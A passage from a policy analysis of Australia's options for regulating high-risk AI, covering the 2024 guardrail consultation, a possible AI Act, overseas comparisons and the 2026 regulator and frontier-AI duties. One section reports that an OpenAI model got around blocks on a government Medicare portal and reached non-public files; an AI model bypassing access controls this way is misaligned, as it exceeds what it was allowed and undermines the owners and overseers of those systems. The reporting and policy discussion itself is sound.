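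The Law Society of New South Wales, a member of the Law Council, had pointed this out in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its contribution to the submission. It described Option 2 as a middle ground that could expand the powers of existing regulators but was unlikely to cover AI developers. It did not choose between the three options. It expected Option 1 to take longer because agencies would have to review and amend so many laws, and thought Option 3 might fit better with overseas laws but would probably overlap with existing Australian law and need frequent amendment.

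The Law Society wanted the guardrails to have a basis in legislation, and compared them with the Australian Privacy Principles, which are broad rules interpreted with the help of guidance. The comparison shows how flexible principles can be enforceable, but it does not particularly favour Option 2, because the Privacy Act makes the privacy principles binding directly, without other laws having to refer to them.

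AusPayNet generally supported mandatory guardrails and wanted them to be consistent across the economy but flexible for different sectors. Option 2 fits that aim, though so could an AI Act with room for sector rules. AusPayNet's examples show why a payments regulator might want to tailor the framework. If a bank had to notify customers every time AI checked a card payment for fraud, customers would soon ignore the notices, and detailed explanations could help criminals avoid detection. AusPayNet suggested that general information in terms and conditions or privacy policies might be enough for some systems.

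There is no published count of how submissions split among the three options. The regulators' views are not a reliable guide to that split, because regulators know the existing system unusually well and have an unusually large stake in keeping it.

### Combining the options or introducing them in stages

Several respondents did not treat the options as strict alternatives. Ai Group wanted to combine Options 1 and 2, and the Law Council wanted to limit AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI until a fuller review could draw on more evidence.

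The OAIC made the most developed proposal, under which the government would strengthen existing laws first and only then introduce a way to enforce the guardrails. It could consider a new AI regulator later, once people understood the harms and the gaps better. For privacy, the first stage would include reforms already under discussion, such as duties to handle personal information fairly and reasonably and to assess the privacy effects of high-risk activities before starting them. The OAIC also suggested that codes under the Privacy Act could contain many of the guardrails' requirements.

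The OAIC wanted a strong coordinating body that could send complaints to the right regulator and help regulators take joint enforcement action. It pointed to Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has its own chief executive and staff and has set up a hub where innovators can get combined advice from its member regulators. A similar body would help the employer using the hiring tool, who might otherwise have to ask several agencies the same question, but it would not give any of those agencies power over the developer.

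Starting with existing laws is sensible because a regulator with inadequate powers cannot do much with a new guardrail. But the government could stop after the first stage. The OAIC set no date for the second stage, and the government dropped the guardrails without reaching it.

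## Option 3: a stand-alone Australian AI Act

Under Option 3, Parliament would pass an AI Act that defines high-risk AI, sets out the ten guardrails and provides the powers to enforce them. Developers and deployers would have to follow the guardrails whether or not any other law covered them. This is the only option that would be sure to cover the overseas company that makes the hiring tool.

### What the Act would do

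An AI Act would create new powers, so Parliament could use it to require testing and conformity assessments before AI systems are released in any field, including recruitment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected an Act to make both definitions and enforcement consistent, whereas a framework law would make only definitions consistent.

An independent AI regulator would enforce the guardrails. The department was open to creating a new body or giving an existing one wider powers. A new body would need time to hire staff and build expertise. An existing one could start sooner, but a privacy regulator, for example, would have a lot to learn about credit scoring or industrial software. Either way, existing regulators would keep their current functions, and the AI regulator would oversee the guardrails where existing laws left gaps.

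The department planned a mapping exercise to find those gaps first, which sounds much like the review that agencies would do under Option 1. The department counted efficiency as a benefit of Option 3, because Parliament could pass one Act instead of amending many. That would save a lot of drafting, but officials would still have to go through the existing laws.

### Carve-outs for sectors with their own rules

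Many businesses that use AI already answer to a regulator, and an AI Act could make them prove the same thing under two laws. To avoid this, the department proposed carve-outs, which would exempt activities that another law already regulates to the same standard. The Act would set a baseline, and a sector's own law would prevail where it met or exceeded it. Commonwealth agencies and regulators could agree on the carve-outs. The government could also tailor duties for national security and law enforcement.

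The department suggested that an Act could exclude businesses already subject to the TGA's rules on software-based medical devices. If it did, the maker of the diagnostic software would deal only with the TGA, as under Option 1.

However, the department described carve-outs in two ways. In its general account, a sector law's obligations prevail if they are at least as strict as the AI Act's, which suggests comparing the two laws duty by duty. In its medical device example, the Act excludes the whole field. Suppose the device rules cover safety testing well but do not require anyone to tell patients about the AI. Under a duty-by-duty comparison, the TGA handles the testing and the AI Act still requires the notice, so two regulators are involved. If the Act excludes the whole field, there is only one regulator, but patients get no notice unless Parliament also changes the device rules. The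 department did not say which approach it preferred.

The hiring tool would not be exempt from testing, because no existing law requires the developer to test it. If the developer sold access without the required checks, the regulator could act before the tool had rejected anyone. Employers might still argue that their duty to tell applicants about the tool overlaps with the Privacy Act, and that the privacy-policy disclosures it requires from December 2026 are enough notice, though few applicants read privacy policies.

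The regulator might struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff or assets in Australia. It would have more leverage if the Act also banned employers from using uncertified tools, because the developer would then lose its Australian customers.

The department thought carve-outs would encourage regulators and industry to clarify how existing laws apply to AI. They probably would, since a business that likes its current regulator would want to avoid the new one. But it would also have a reason to argue that weak rules were equivalent to the guardrails. Much would depend on who judged equivalence, which the department left agencies to negotiate.

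### The Canadian and European models

The department based Option 3 more closely on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) than on the European Union's AI Act. Both classify AI by risk and set testing, transparency and accountability requirements for riskier systems and general-purpose models. They differ mainly in how they treat existing law.

AIDA, introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have filled gaps in existing law. It excluded AI in medical devices because Canada already regulated them, and the adequacy of other laws was one factor in deciding whether a system was "high-impact". Its regulator would also have helped other regulators deal with AI.

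The EU Act goes further. It bans some uses outright and is enforced by both an AI Office in the European Commission and separate authorities in each of the 27 member states. It also treats many medical devices that use AI as high-risk, and their makers must meet its requirements as part of the assessment already required under device law. The maker of the diagnostic software therefore has to satisfy two laws in Europe, but would have had only one to satisfy in Canada. The EU also wanted to unify the rules across its single market, which is less of a concern for a country with one national parliament.

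Canada never passed AIDA. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so its carve-outs remain untested. The department had also listed compatibility with Canada and the EU as a benefit of Option 3, but that argument is weaker without a Canadian Act.

The EU Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The department wrote that high-risk systems would have 36 months to comply, but that period applied to AI in products such as medical devices. For listed uses such as recruitment, the original deadline was 24 months, or August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and by August 2028 for products. An Australian Act would have faced a similar problem,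 because assessors need fairly precise criteria.

### The department's case for an Act, and its limits

The department thought Option 3 would be the most consistent of the three and would leave no gaps between regulatory regimes. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models. A company that trains one may sell it to banks, hospitals and schools, so no single sector's law is a natural place to regulate it.

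A single regulator could also build up expertise in AI and share it with other regulators, though the Tech Council feared that having one would discourage the others from developing their own. Both could happen, but the TGA already has a reason to hire people who understand diagnostic software, while no regulator has as clear a reason to hire people who can test recruitment software before it goes on sale.

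The department recognised three limitations: duplicate obligations, the need for more coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up or expand a regulator. It said good drafting, including carve-outs, could reduce the first two. Drafting would not help much with the third.

### Who wanted an AI Act

Some supporters of strong rules did not insist on a stand-alone Act. In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, the Human Technology Institute (2024) at the University of Technology Sydney considered either Option 2 or Option 3 suitable "with careful drafting". It was more interested in what the law contained and how people could enforce it than in the choice between the two. Edward Santow, one of the institute's directors, co-wrote the submission and was a member of the government's temporary AI Expert Group.

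It wanted to require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to comply with the guardrails. It also proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its impact unless they can show otherwise, so an employer could not avoid liability simply by blaming a hiring tool.

The institute also proposed a "piggy-back" provision, borrowed from section 39(1) of Victoria's human rights charter. It would help people who already have a legal claim, so an applicant suing an employer for discrimination, for example, could add that the employer had ignored the guardrails. This would avoid creating a new right to sue, but it would not help someone with no existing claim against the developer, so a regulator would still be needed.

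Other recommendations would have changed how an Act classified AI. Developers could ask an independent authority to review their assessment of whether a system was high-risk, which would reduce the uncertainty that comes with principles. The assessment would count public benefits as well as harms. The institute opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies, and wanted an independent process to decide each exception. Organisations that could demonstrate compliance would get some protection from liability and preference in government contracts.

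Politicians gave clearer support to a separate law. In November 2024 a Senate committee with a Labor chair and a Greens deputy chair published its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee called for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The law would include a non-exhaustive list of specific high-risk uses. This is a sensible answer to the department's question about principles and lists, because a company selling hiring software could check the list for its product, while a dangerous new product could still be high-risk without appearing there.

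The Finance Sector Union backed the call for dedicated legislation, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. The union also welcomed a recommendation about workers that it had pushed for.

In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition committee members McGrath and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but they wanted protections for cyber security, intellectual property and democratic institutions that did not get in the way of AI's opportunities.

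Ed Husic, who had released the proposals as industry minister, lost his ministry in May 2025 and called for an economy-wide AI Act that August. The government instead dropped the guardrails in December. It tabled its response to the Senate committee almost four months later, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

### The standards announced in July 2026

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate "Australian Standards for AI". White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called the new direction a significant shift from relying on voluntary instruments and existing laws.

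However, the standards were mostly about large data centres, as Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described them in *AI in Australia's interests*. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their demand on it when necessary, and use water as efficiently as possible. The ministers also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. These measures were not a return to Option 3, because none of them would require anyone to test a hiring tool, for example.

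The same day, the government set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office's job is to coordinate agencies, design and legislate the standards, and "unlock AI training in Australia". It is a policy office rather than the independent regulator described in Option 3.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The government did not yet know that an OpenAI model had broken into one of its websites a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that on 18 June the model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal and reached non-public files. Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. The data was aggregated and has since become public.

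OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the data involved. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

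The guardrails would have only partly covered the breach, though people might see it as proof that Australia should have adopted Option 3. A conformity assessment is due before a system goes on the market, and this model was still a prototype in training. The duties to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and to disclose certain training runs might have helped, but none of the ten guardrails would have required anyone to tell the government quickly when something went wrong.

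In October, a parliamentary committee set up in August advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

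### The November 2026 regulator and six duties

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The duties would apply to any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Most of the duties roughly match one of the guardrails.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest guardrail from 2024 |
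|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Guardrail 3, on security and data |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Guardrail 2, on risk management |
| Notify the government quickly of incidents | None; under Guardrail 8, deployers would report incidents to developers |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Guardrails 4 and 10, though the department had not decided who would do the assessments |
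| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Guardrail 1, on publishing an accountability process |
| Comply with updated standards as technology changes | None |

The plan has two of the main features of Option 3: duties that bind developers directly and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties. In one way the plan goes further than the 2024 proposals, because the security duty explicitly covers the development stage, when the Medicare breach happened.

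But the plan has no general rules for high-risk uses of AI. The developer of the hiring tool would have no duties under the plan unless it was also a frontier AI company. If the developer had built the tool on a frontier model, someone might have evaluated that model for serious risks such as hacking, but probably not for bias against women in Australian job applications. The maker of the diagnostic software would continue to deal with the TGA. The plan also has no equivalent of the guardrails a rejected applicant would be most likely to use, Guardrails 6 and 7, which cover telling people about AI and letting them challenge its decisions.

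The EU Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is somewhat overstated. Australia may still be early in setting up a regulator specifically for frontier companies.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended), and another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply with regulation. EconoTimes noted that these recommendations were separate from the six duties, and that the possible criminal law changes included a "failure to prevent" offence.

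The regulator needs legislation before it can enforce anything. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the six duties would go into the same pending bill as the data centre and copyright rules. In July the government had expected to legislate those standards in early 2027. As of 10 November, it had not set a date for introducing the safety legislation or given any penalty amounts, and it promised more consultation. A single bill might save time, but a dispute over copyright could delay the safety duties.

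OpenAI told reporters it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the standards would improve security but that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. According to So, she wanted Australia to attract the computing power used for training and saw copyright licensing as the first barrier. Training models locally would probably give the regulator better access to them. But the six duties depend on a company wanting to operate in Australia, not on where it trains its models, so the regulator should have some leverage even if the models are trained elsewhere.

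The parliamentary committee's final report, published in late November, made more than 40 recommendations. It supported training frontier AI in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* thought the recommendations were a solid start, provided the government acted on them.
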